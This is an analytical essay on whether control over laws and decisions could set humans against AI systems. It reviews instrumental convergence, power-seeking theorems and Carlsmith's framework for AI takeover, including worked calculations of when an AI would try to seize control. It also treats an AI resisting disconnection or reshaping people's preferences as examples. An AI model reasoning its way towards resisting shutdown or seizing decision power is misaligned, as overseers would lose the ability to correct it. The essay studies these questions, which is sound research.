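# Control over laws and decisions as a source of conflict between humans and AI systems with different material needs

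## What is the final say, and why might it be contested when material needs are not?

Humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have different material needs, meaning the physical inputs they require to keep existing and working. Humans need food, clean water and surroundings within a narrow temperature range. AI systems are software and need electricity, computer chips and cooling. Because these needs differ so much, some writers infer that humans and even very capable AI systems could live side by side with little to fight over.

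One version of the inference comes from ecology. Bardi's *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, starts from a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled Paramecium into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. The experiment illustrates the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. Bardi grants that people and AI systems compete today, since solar panels and farms both take up land, but he expects the competition to pass. Panels do best in deserts, where few people have ever lived, and he estimates that roughly thirty to forty per cent of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for humans. Orbit is better still for panels, because one there receives 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, against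 an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. He therefore expects AI systems to move mostly to space, separated from humans by something like a mountain's treeline, above which grass grows without competition from trees.

Another version of the argument is that an AI could limit its own appetite for resources. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes Smith's argument that an AI able to rewrite its utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, would have no use for unlimited water, energy or land. It could give itself a bliss point, a level of consumption past which more adds nothing. Smith thinks humanity is already moving that way, because consumption of goods in rich societies has levelled off and spending has shifted towards services.

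An early objection was practical. World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015) pointed out that an AI system would need a great deal of space and energy, that humans are in charge of both, and that they may not be willing to part with them. That objection already moves some way from what each party needs to who is in charge of it. A more general reply goes the whole way and would apply even if nothing were in short supply. It has four numbered premises, the last of which doubles as the conclusion:

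1. Control over decisions helps with almost any final goal, a final goal being what an agent values for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
2. Two parties cannot both have the final say on one question.
3. Humans and some AI systems will have goals that make this control worth having.
4. So they have a reason for conflict even if their material needs never overlap.

The argument does not assume that AI systems dislike humans. It depends heavily on the words "control" and "final say", which people use loosely in ordinary speech.

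### Who decides about the grid

Suppose a public electricity regulator has statutory power to set prices and to tell network companies which customers to connect. If it orders a company to connect a new hospital before a new data centre and the company refuses, the regulator can go to court. If the company defies the court, the police can step in.

The regulator has formal authority over the connection, meaning that a law, contract or charter gives it the right to decide. It may still lack effective control, which is the ability to determine what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model that explains this gap between what they call formal and real authority by differences in information. A superior with the formal right can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she will refrain if he knows much more than she does and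 their aims are similar enough. An overloaded or hurried superior therefore ends up approving what others propose.

In the model, the superior learns the merits of the options with probability E and the subordinate learns them with probability e. The subordinate has real authority when only he is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. In an invented example, if the regulator's commissioners understand one case in five and their staff understand nine in ten, the staff effectively decide 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of all cases, although the commissioners sign every order.

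How much the commissioners lose by this depends on what the staff want. Aghion and Tirole put the superior's expected gain at E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B, minus a term for the effort she spends on learning. B is her gain from her own favourite option, and α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the share of B she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead. She loses little by signing unread when α is near 1, because the two want almost the same thing, but when α is near 0 she gets almost nothing from the cases he settles, even though her legal right to decide is unchanged.

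Political authority is recognised standing to make and enforce rules and to expect others to obey them. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates three stronger senses that philosophers give the term: being justified in issuing directives and enforcing them by coercion, having the power to place others under a moral duty by issuing them, and having a right to rule that corresponds to the subjects' duties. Most contemporary political philosophers distinguish all of these from de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps public order and people generally obey its commands because many of them, or enough of its officials, believe it has the right to give them. On one widely held view, described in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, a state can have effective authority of this kind without being legitimate. The four premises require only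 authority in the descriptive sense, which the regulator has if the courts, the police and the network company treat its order as binding, whether or not they ought to.

Effective control and formal authority over a power grid can belong to different parties. An intruder who takes over the grid's computers can black out the city, and so has effective control for an hour or two, but nobody regards the blackout as an official decision. Conversely, a regulator whose orders the police have stopped enforcing may keep its statute, offices and formal authority for years while companies connect whomever they like to the grid.

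The final say is the ability to settle a question so that no one else can overturn the decision, including the question of who decides. Our regulator lacks it because the company can appeal, a court can quash the order, and parliament can rewrite the statute under which the regulator acts. We can find who has the final say on the hospital's connection by tracing who can reverse each decision until no one can. The question of who decides matters because a body may win every dispute about connections, yet someone else could still take away its mandate. The final say depends on what others can undo in practice, so it is closer to effective control than to formal authority. If parliament votes and the people or programs running the grid carry on as before, the vote has not settled anything.

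Premise 2 treats the final say as a rival good, meaning that one party having it prevents another from having it. A megawatt-hour of electricity is rival because a data centre can't use it once a hospital has, whereas a weather forecast is not rival because both can read it. The final say on a single question is rival by definition, because if two parties could each overturn the other's decision, neither would have the final say.

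### Needs and goals

A difference in material needs does not show whether two parties' goals are compatible, so it is not enough to establish that they will coexist peacefully. A need is something a party requires to keep going, while a goal is something it tries to bring about. Two neighbours who eat the same bread and drink from the same river can disagree over whether their valley should stay a marsh or become a reservoir. A shepherd and a sheepdog have different needs but can share the goal of bringing in a flock. An AI system would need electricity whether its goal was to cure a disease or to raise one company's profits, so its goal cannot be inferred from its need for electricity.

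Goals that look compatible may still conflict if they require the same resource. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps she sees in the argument that AI threatens human existence, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could settle on red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably at odds. They would compete for that energy even if both had everything they needed to survive and those needs did not overlap.

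Grace's case still involves a shortage, but people and AI systems can contest the final say without one. Suppose the grid has power to spare, and the regulator must decide whether a human official may order a data centre disconnected at any time, for any reason. People who want to be able to correct mistakes have reason to want that power. An AI system running in the data centre would do worse at almost any task if someone disconnected it, so it has reason to want the opposite rule. They conflict even though the humans have no use for the data centre's electricity, because the grid can have only one rule about disconnection.

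In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) gives an extreme example of humans having their material needs met without having control. He imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans have enough to run a flourishing society but no say in the broadest course of civilisation. Bales calls this loss disenfranchisement. He distinguishes it from incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build decent lives, and from domination, in which someone holds illegitimate power over them. He concedes that some readers will not call this case disempowerment, since people can still flourish. Human disempowerment is usually defined as humanity's loss of the ability to shape its own future. By that definition, the case is at best partial, because humans still shape what happens on Earth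 but nothing beyond it.

Humans could also lose the final say on Earth in the future Bardi forecasts, even though each side has what it needs to go on living. AI systems may keep some equatorial land, and humans get the temperate and polar regions. The AI systems mine the remaining minerals, while the human population shrinks, its technology probably declines, and it does not expand into space. Bardi does not discuss who would decide the boundary between the two territories, or what would happen if the humans wanted to move it. He bases his reassurance on the belief, which he labels as speculative, that a superior intelligence will be merciful.

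### What would test each premise

Premise 1 applies instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Bales argues that this claim is fundamentally about power-to, the capacity to get things done, which money or a new technology may provide as well as a seat in parliament. A say over laws that bind other people is power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Supporting Premise 1 therefore requires a reason to think that power-over is useful for almost any goal. Bales offers two possible reasons. With power over humans, an AI system could use their labour, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Whether such reasons hold for nearly every goal is discussed under "Why would control over decisions help with almost any goal?"

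Premise 2 is secure as long as "control" means the final say on one question. It becomes doubtful if the term is broadened to include influence or capability in general, which is why the question "Is one side's control always the other side's loss?" is a test of the premise.

The human half of premise 3 needs little defence, given how hard people fight over elections and constitutions, but the AI half has met open disbelief. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* finds it puzzling, from a neuroscientist's point of view, that anyone expects a machine to want to take over the world. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* attributes the fear to projection, arguing that natural selection shaped humans and gorillas but not AI, and that intelligence alone does not determine what an agent wants. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI systems would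 want dominance for its own sake. It is weaker against premise 3, which says only that some AI systems value control as a means to other ends.

The harder difficulty for premise 3 is that an AI system's goals may be limited in scope. Bales contrasts a trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, with one that aims to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The advisory system would have little reason to care who writes the laws. Grace makes the same point with a timed game of chess, in which a player who cares most about winning should not stop to gather resources for playing better. Smith's AI with a bliss point may be another example, if a satisfied system stops caring about rules as well as land. Premise 3 may also depend on a system's capability. A weak system could not get power over humans, and Bales suggests that a very strong one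 might not bother, because it would have little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger. Premise 3 would then hold only for systems in between. It can be tested by asking "If humans and AI systems need different things, what is left to fight over?", which concerns the goals, and "Is control over decisions already moving to AI systems?", which concerns the facts so far.

Premise 4 claims a reason for conflict, but a party with a reason to fight can have a better reason not to. Bardi's own evidence for peace includes chimpanzees and bonobos, which he says keep a foothold in African forests because they never competed directly with humans. Whether such cases bear on the premise is the subject of "Does the comparison with great apes leave out the contest over authority?" The remaining question, "Could humans and AI systems share authority by agreement?", is about how far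 the reason would push the parties towards a fight. Animals that cannot negotiate sometimes avoid fighting. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander close to their young, and the wolves leave the young alone even though they would be easy prey. According to *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, the leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, which are an easier meal.

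## Why would control over decisions help with almost any goal?

The idea behind premise 1, instrumental convergence, goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, who both listed means that would serve almost any final goal. One is staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. Their lists also included resources, information, better reasoning and protecting one's present goals from change. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither said much about power as such. Later writers did, because most of the listed means increase what an agent can do.

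Bostrom combined instrumental convergence with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. If he is right, we cannot infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but we may still be able to predict some of the means it will use.

Turner and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model in detail before criticising the use people make of it. An agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The POWER of a state s measures how well an agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to care about:

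POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best course of action from s, and E is the average. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power concerns the future. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can instead move in one step to any of three other states and stay there, its starting state has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

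The theorems generalise this to any beliefs about what an agent finds rewarding, by considering every way of swapping the rewards among the states. If one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many of these cases as it has less. Under similar conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is the best choice in at least as many cases as moving away from it. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

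### An agent with random goals

These theorems cover agents that add up rewards over time, and Tarsney wanted a result without that assumption. His agent faces a decision tree, in which its own choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Tarsney assumes nothing about which outcomes the agent prefers.

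To represent our ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities for outcomes at random, under three conditions. First, no outcome is favoured in advance, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely agent. Second, every region of possible utilities has some probability, including those that represent goals that seem odd. Third, agents that value all outcomes equally have probability zero, since such an agent effectively has no goals. He calls the result a random agent. If two options tie, the agent picks between them at random.

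He then distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose the random agent must choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher on some measure of power. The measure is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every way of drawing the utilities that meets his conditions.

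Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence how likely outcomes are. Every position gives an agent a set of lotteries to choose from, where a lottery assigns probabilities to the outcomes, and a wider set means more power. The simplest sense of "wider" is inclusion, where one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. Suppose our electricity regulator can adopt one of three rules about data centres: an official may disconnect them at any time, only with a court's permission, or never. An AI system that can choose among the three rules has more power by inclusion than one that must accept the first. It cannot do worse, because it could pick the first rule, and it may do better. Tarsney proves on this basis that inclusion is strictly convergent. It is not absolutely convergent, because the agent may like the first rule best, in which case the extra choices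 don't benefit it.

If the agent never values two rules equally, we can calculate how likely it is to take the wider choice. One time in three, the first rule is its favourite and it flips a coin between the two positions. Otherwise it takes the wider choice. The total probability is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. With ten possible rules, it is 95 per cent.

Interiority is a stricter condition, which requires every lottery in the weaker position to lie strictly inside the set that the stronger position offers, so that the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Because the agent prefers some outcomes to others, it can always do slightly better this way, and Tarsney proves that interiority is absolutely convergent. He suggests money, energy and computing power as rough examples, because more of them raises an agent's chance of success at whatever it attempts.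 Survival usually meets at least the inclusion condition, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

Both notions apply only when one set of lotteries contains the other, and real choices nearly always rule something out. Tarsney's third notion, permuted inclusion, does not depend on which outcomes the lotteries concern. One position ranks above another if, after we relabel the outcomes, the weaker set fits inside the stronger one without filling it. This notion is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, one path leads to outcome A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. The other path offers two lotteries, which both leave C at 1/6 but give B either 1/2 or 2/3. The second path has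 more options, yet an agent will take the first if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, so a random agent is equally likely to take either. Tarsney restores strict convergence by requiring the relabelled set to lie in the interior of the larger one.

Control over more decisions is not always more attractive. For example, an AI system whose goal depends on the electricity grid may not want to trade its say over the grid for control of both the schools and the fisheries.

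Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be convergent in the way he wants, so no further refinement would rank every pair of positions. In a political version of his proof, there are four possible laws. An agent with a veto can strike one out, after which chance picks among the other three. An agent with a right to sponsor can raise one law's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If the agent finds one law intolerable and the rest perfectly good, the veto is worth 1 to it and sponsorship 5/6. If it wants a single law and finds the rest worthless, the veto is worth 1/3 and sponsorship 1/2. Which power a random agent would choose depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, which Tarsney's conditions do not specify.

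These gaps matter less for agents that could become very powerful. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position can be worth more to an agent of this kind. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can do make only small differences to its expected utility. He therefore expects convergence to be most useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems with a good chance of getting such power, unless they are already well off without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. He expects it to be much less useful in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have no hope of getting such power and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. The final say over one regulator's decisions is far from absolute power, but the final say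 over who decides every question, with enforcement that nobody could resist, would come close to it.

### Holding the final say and trying to get it

Whoever has the final say can still choose what the other side would have chosen, so having the final say roughly fits inclusion. This partly answers Bales's point that instrumental convergence is about power-to, whereas a say over laws is power-over, or authority over others. Tarsney's measures all concern power-to, since they compare what an agent can bring about. But if other people can block an outcome or switch the agent off, authority over them increases what it can bring about, whether or not it enjoys giving orders. Authority adds nothing if nobody would stand in the agent's way. The section "Is one side's control always the other side's loss?" covers how far one party's gain in power must be another's loss.

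The argument that control over decisions helps with almost any goal holds only roughly, partly because some goals are about who decides. An AI system that wants humans to govern themselves can't achieve this by governing them, even if it passes every law they would have passed. Taking over would therefore remove one of its options, which is to have humans choose the rules. Deciding also takes effort, and a new ruler has to work out what the others would have done before it can make the same decisions.

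Inclusion does not apply to trying to get the final say, because a failed attempt can leave an AI system worse off than if it had not tried. Suppose the system values its position under human rule at 0.6, ruling at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If its chance of success is q, the expected value of an attempt is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, so it should try only if q is greater than 0.6. With a 50% chance of success, it would do better to leave humans in charge, even though it would much rather rule.

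Tarsney considers the same kind of gamble in general form. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain more power by interiority, but it may refuse any risk to gain more power by inclusion, since the added options could be worthless to it.

### When takeover is not easy

The threshold of 0.6 follows from three invented values. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024) lists considerations that could change them, and Carlsmith revised the list in a later essay. An AI system faces the decision only if it makes plans, carries them out coherently and considers plans for seizing power. It must also care about some result in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Bales's one-minute trading adviser would not meet this last condition.

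If those conditions hold, Carlsmith compares the system's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with roughly even odds of getting away with it. Her satisfaction is how much she likes staying in her job. Her ambition is how much she wants the money, given that she would have to spend it abroad under a false identity. Her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal, and her failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid outcomes like getting caught.

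The earlier example can include these attitudes. Let H be the value of human rule to the AI system, F the value of a failed attempt, and S the value of success after subtracting for anything the system dislikes doing to achieve it. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds (H − F)/(S − F). The values in the table are again invented.

| Case | H | S | F | Chance of success needed |
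|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| The system is more satisfied under human rule | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Winning damages the world it would rule, or requires acts it dislikes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 75% |
| Failure costs it little | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |

Carlsmith urges great care, on ethical and practical grounds, with making failure as unpleasant as possible for AI systems, an approach the last row might suggest. He is more interested in limiting what AI systems can do while also trying to shape what they want. Societies prevent crime in a similar way, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

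Much of the classic writing on AI risk could ignore these trade-offs because it imagined a system that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Carlsmith explains that such a system would need only a slight preference for ruling, because it would almost never fail and could probably find a route that avoided any rule it had against lying or killing. In Bostrom's example, an AI system told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world in order to check again and again that it has succeeded. But if the system is already 99.9 per cent sure of its paperclip, ruling the world could add at most 0.001 to its expected utility, so even a 1 per cent chance that the attempt would end with the paperclip destroyed is reason enough not to try.

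Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that, if AI capabilities rise very fast, the first superintelligent system could easily take over. He does not think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already be helping with security and oversight, and rival developers would have strong systems too. Several AI systems might take over together, but they would have to coordinate, and if their values differed, each would probably get less of what it wanted, which lowers S. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader vulnerability, in which humans keep control only if they successfully restrict AI systems or the systems choose not to seize it.

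Some of the disagreement is about H. Replying to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI system could sell its services and accumulate wealth lawfully, whereas a violent takeover would be costly and might fail. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that AI systems would value the best peaceful option at very close to zero, because their values would barely overlap with ours. If Barnett is right, the threshold could be well above 0.6, but if the commenter is right, almost any chance of success would be worth taking. Even an AI system that grew rich by lawful trade would have reason to care who could change the laws on property and contract, so the contest over authority would remain.

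### What would random goals favour?

Gallow's objections in *Instrumental Divergence* center on the difference between having control and trying to get it. He accepts that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but says he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers what agents will probably pursue from what would be useful to them, and Gallow denies that this follows. He also thinks the claim that power is useful can be made trivially true. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful in the same way that free birthday candles are.

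Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This differs from the 5/6 calculated above because Gallow and Tarsney count outcomes differently. Gallow allows Sia to care about everything that happens, including what she does. "Sia ruled and adopted the first rule" and "humans ruled and adopted the first rule" are then different outcomes, and she might prefer either. Sia's options as ruler therefore no longer include the outcome she would get under human rule.

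Gallow still finds three biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires in many decisions, and to make choices that give her more choices later. The third bias applies to authority. If Sia takes the final say over disconnecting data centres, she can choose among three worlds, one for each rule she might adopt. If she declines, she gets a fourth world, in which humans adopt the first rule. Provided her desires for the four worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, her favourite is among the first three with probability 3/4. So even on Gallow's way of counting, if Sia's desires are random, she will probably prefer to hold the final say when doing so has no drawbacks.

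He warns against drawing alarming conclusions from such biases. A bias towards later choices would not necessarily make Sia protect her own life. He imagines a game in which she can stop and be safe, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. The bias makes her more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Eliminating humans might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. And an act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but most will say neither.

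These points are a strong reply to the claim Gallow is targeting, that building a superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. They weaken premise 1 less. Whoever has the final say can also settle who decides, and so has many later choices. The third bias therefore supports seeking authority better than it supports seeking survival. Tarsney answers the charge of triviality by saying that his results also concern what agents would give up for power, as in the gamble described earlier. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

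The assumption of random desires is harder to defend, though dropping it could strengthen either side of the argument. Companies build AI systems largely to get results. A system that cares about the result but not about who decided resembles Tarsney's agent more than Sia, so inclusion applies to it. But a company could also train a system to leave certain decisions to people, and that system would care a great deal about who decided.

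### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking tend to merge. The first, goal realization, is that for a wide range of final goals and situations, some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal. The second, goal pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third, catastrophic goal pursuit, is that such agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He argues that the case for existential risk needs the third claim, and that the leading arguments do not establish it.

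Thorstad illustrates the step from realization to pursuit with a bank robbery. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Since he assumes he would get away with it, risk cannot explain his refusal. In Carlsmith's terms, the reason is inhibition. His dislike of the robbery makes S lower than H, so no chance of success is high enough to make him try it.

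Whether AI systems would have similar scruples depends partly on their training. Thorstad accepts that they may end up with goals their makers did not intend. In one experiment he cites, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he argues that such cases involve very simple systems and fall far short of the indifference to human disempowerment that a catastrophe would require. He also gave the language model GPT-4o a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a language model can recognise an appalling plan, but only weak evidence of how a system would act with real power at stake. The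 section "Is control over decisions already moving to AI systems?" covers what deployed systems have done.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the use of Turner and colleagues' theorems is that the theorems mainly support a claim about shutdown. They may show why an agent bent on disempowering humanity would resist being switched off, but not why it would have that goal. This is a serious gap in an argument about existential catastrophe. It matters less here, because an AI system that resisted being switched off in order to finish an ordinary task would already be contesting who makes the final decision.

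Thorstad raises another objection by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If more options attract most agents, they will go to Dreamland and stay there, and the danger has an easy remedy. If a clever agent would see that the states are all much alike, then the number of options was a poor guide to its behaviour. The objection works against arguments that only count options, including the 3/4 calculated for Sia, which falls to 2/3 if she regards the second and third rules as the same. It does not work against plain inclusion, because Dreamland does not contain the lotteries that the agent gives up by going there, whereas the final say does, at least for an agent that does not care who decides.

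Thorstad's remaining objection is that reshuffling an agent's values shows little about how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. With blackmail and murder added to the list, many more reshuffled versions of him would commit some crime. But that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. He likewise expects even an imperfectly trained superintelligent system to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting itself down.

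Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an intrinsic aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an intrinsic attraction to it. A tendency towards power may therefore remain, though no goal could then be absolutely convergent. This reply weakens as we learn about the agent, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. He allows that they might predictably be averse to power, or so close to human values that any power they gained would be harmless.

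Premise 1 therefore holds as a claim about goal realization. An agent that cares about results other parties could block, and not about who decides, will do at least as well with the final say as without it, provided it gives up nothing to get that power. Premise 4 can use this as the agent's reason to compete, but predicting an actual struggle requires a claim about goal pursuit. Whether the agent would pursue control depends on its scruples, its satisfaction with human rule and its chance of winning. The struggle need not be catastrophic. People who would never rob a bank still vote, lobby and go to court over banking law, and an AI system could contest the rule on disconnection by similar means without trying to rule the world.

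## Is one side's control always the other side's loss?

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether one party can gain power only if another loses it. The dispute matters for premise 2, which is secure when control means the final say on one question, but not when it means influence or capability more broadly. If power in this broader sense is zero-sum, anything that makes AI systems more powerful makes humans less powerful.

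The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small, privileged class was making more and more of the important decisions in the United States. He warned, in an extract reprinted in *C.Wright Mills On*, that as fewer people make the decisions, great events often come to depend on what those people choose. The sociologist Talcott Parsons replied in 1957 that Mills saw power only as something some people hold over others and use to get what they want by stopping others from getting what they want.

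The view that Parsons attributed to Mills is much older than either of them. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, finds it in Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in one work that a man's power is only the amount by which it exceeds another man's, since equal powers destroy each other. Modern writers on international relations have kept this view of power but dropped an older belief that wealth works the same way. Robert Gilpin, for example, accepted that two states can both grow richer, but held that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss.

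Parsons thought power was more like wealth. One family's ownership of a house keeps other families out of it, but a society can build more houses. He defined power as a society's capacity to mobilise its resources for goals the public has committed to, and argued that a society has to produce this capacity before anyone can compete for a share of it. In 1963 he compared this to banking. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends to firms, and the economy grows if the firms invest well. Citizens likewise commit to obeying a government because they expect it to use the extra power for shared goals. His example of growing power was the New Deal, which expanded the American government's role in the economy. Power can also shrink, as he thought it did under McCarthyism, the 1950s campaign of accusations against supposed communists, which destroyed trust much as a bank run does.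 He treated zero-sum politics as a special case that arises when government is purely routine and the total amount of power stays the same.

Even if Parsons was right about the nature of power, Mills could still have been right about who had it. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) objected that Parsons's account was at least as partisan as the one he wanted to replace, and that he dismissed most of the points at issue as unimportant. Read himself objects that Parsons never explained how more power for the whole system becomes more power for the people in it. He compares Parsons to an economist who can measure a country's total output but can say nothing about a typical household's income.

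The historical sociologist Michael Mann avoided this gap by distinguishing two kinds of power. Distributive power is A's power over B, and collective power is what A and B can do together, whether to nature or to a third party. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power*, which traces the distinction to Parsons, describes distributive power as a fixed amount that one side can gain only from the other. According to Domhoff's *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* (2012), collective power came first in human history and distributive power much later. In Mann's account of the first states, which arose around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere, both grew together. These states could do far more than earlier societies, but most of their subjects could no longer leave and had to accept the rulers' terms. An economy run by AI systems could follow the same pattern,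 producing much more in total while most people lost their say in it.

Read concludes that power is variable-sum, meaning that parties can gain or lose it together as well as take it from one another, though he thinks nobody has yet worked out a satisfactory theory of this. In his earlier dissertation, *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), he argued that everyone's power could in principle rise at once if power mainly means the capacity to carry out one's intentions, which is close to what Bales calls power-to. Even power-over can grow on both sides. Read cites the political scientist David Baldwin, who pointed out that two parties can each become better able to influence the other at the same time. When two countries start trading, for instance, each gains something it can threaten to withhold.

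The zero-sum view is most convincing when power means the ability to win a fight, because that depends on relative strength. If humans expect to fight AI systems, better AI capabilities weaken the human position even if they also make humans richer. But this reasoning assumes a conflict, so it cannot be used to argue that there will be one.

### Exclusive control and opposed payoffs

A payoff measures how well an outcome serves a party's own goals. Two parties' payoffs need not be opposed, even if only one party can have the final say on a question. Suppose again that someone must decide whether an official may disconnect a data centre at any time, only with a court's permission, or never. The table gives invented payoffs for humans and for an AI system running in the data centre, on a scale from 0 for each party's worst rule to 1 for its best.

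| Case | Humans' payoffs (any time, court, never) | AI system's payoffs (any time, court, never) | Rule the AI system would choose | What humans lose if it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed payoffs | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | Never | 1 |
| Good compromise | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.8, 1 | Never | 1 |
| Same favourite | 0.6, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.6 | Court | 0 |

In each of these cases, only one party can have the final say. When payoffs are opposed, they add up to 1 whichever rule is chosen, so whatever one side gains, the other loses (a constant-sum game). When there is a good compromise, the court rule gives each side 0.8, so both would prefer it to tossing a coin for the right to decide, which is worth only 0.5 to each. But if the AI system can decide alone, it will choose "never", and humans lose as much as they do when payoffs are opposed. When both sides have the same favourite, humans lose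 nothing by letting the AI system decide.

Agreeing about disconnection is a weak reason to give up the final say in general, though, because the two sides may disagree on later questions. People may also value making the decision themselves. If so, they lose something even when the AI system chooses the rule they prefer.

Payoffs can also match because one party has changed what the other wants. Read discusses the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggested that the supreme exercise of power might be to give people the desires you want them to have, so that they never resist. If an AI system persuaded people that officials should never disconnect a data centre, the table would show no loss to them when the system chose that rule, but they would have no more control than before. Formal game theory takes preferences as fixed, as Read notes, so comparing payoffs would miss this loss.

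Much of the confusion comes from using "zero-sum" for both resources and payoffs. In *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, Demski observes that theft only transfers property and elections only transfer power, but their effects on people's welfare can be far from zero-sum. A commenter on the essay recommends saying that politics is "zero sum in political power". A country has one presidency and a limited number of seats in its legislature, but an election can still leave nearly everyone better or worse off.

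### POWER in a constant-sum game

The definition of POWER in the previous section covers a single agent. In a game, what each player can achieve also depends on what the others do. Stavrianos extended the definition to games in 2021 and proved a theorem about constant-sum games.

He begins by fixing a strategy for every player, which may involve choosing at random. He then asks how well player i could do by responding as well as possible to the others' strategies, and averages the answer over the goals that i might have:

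POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

In this formula, σ is the full set of strategies and σ₋ᵢ is the set without player i's strategy. t is the player's goal, a is its action, and f is its expected payoff. The maximum is over the player's actions, and E is the average over its possible goals. Unlike the single-agent formula, this one has no discount rate because the game is played only once.
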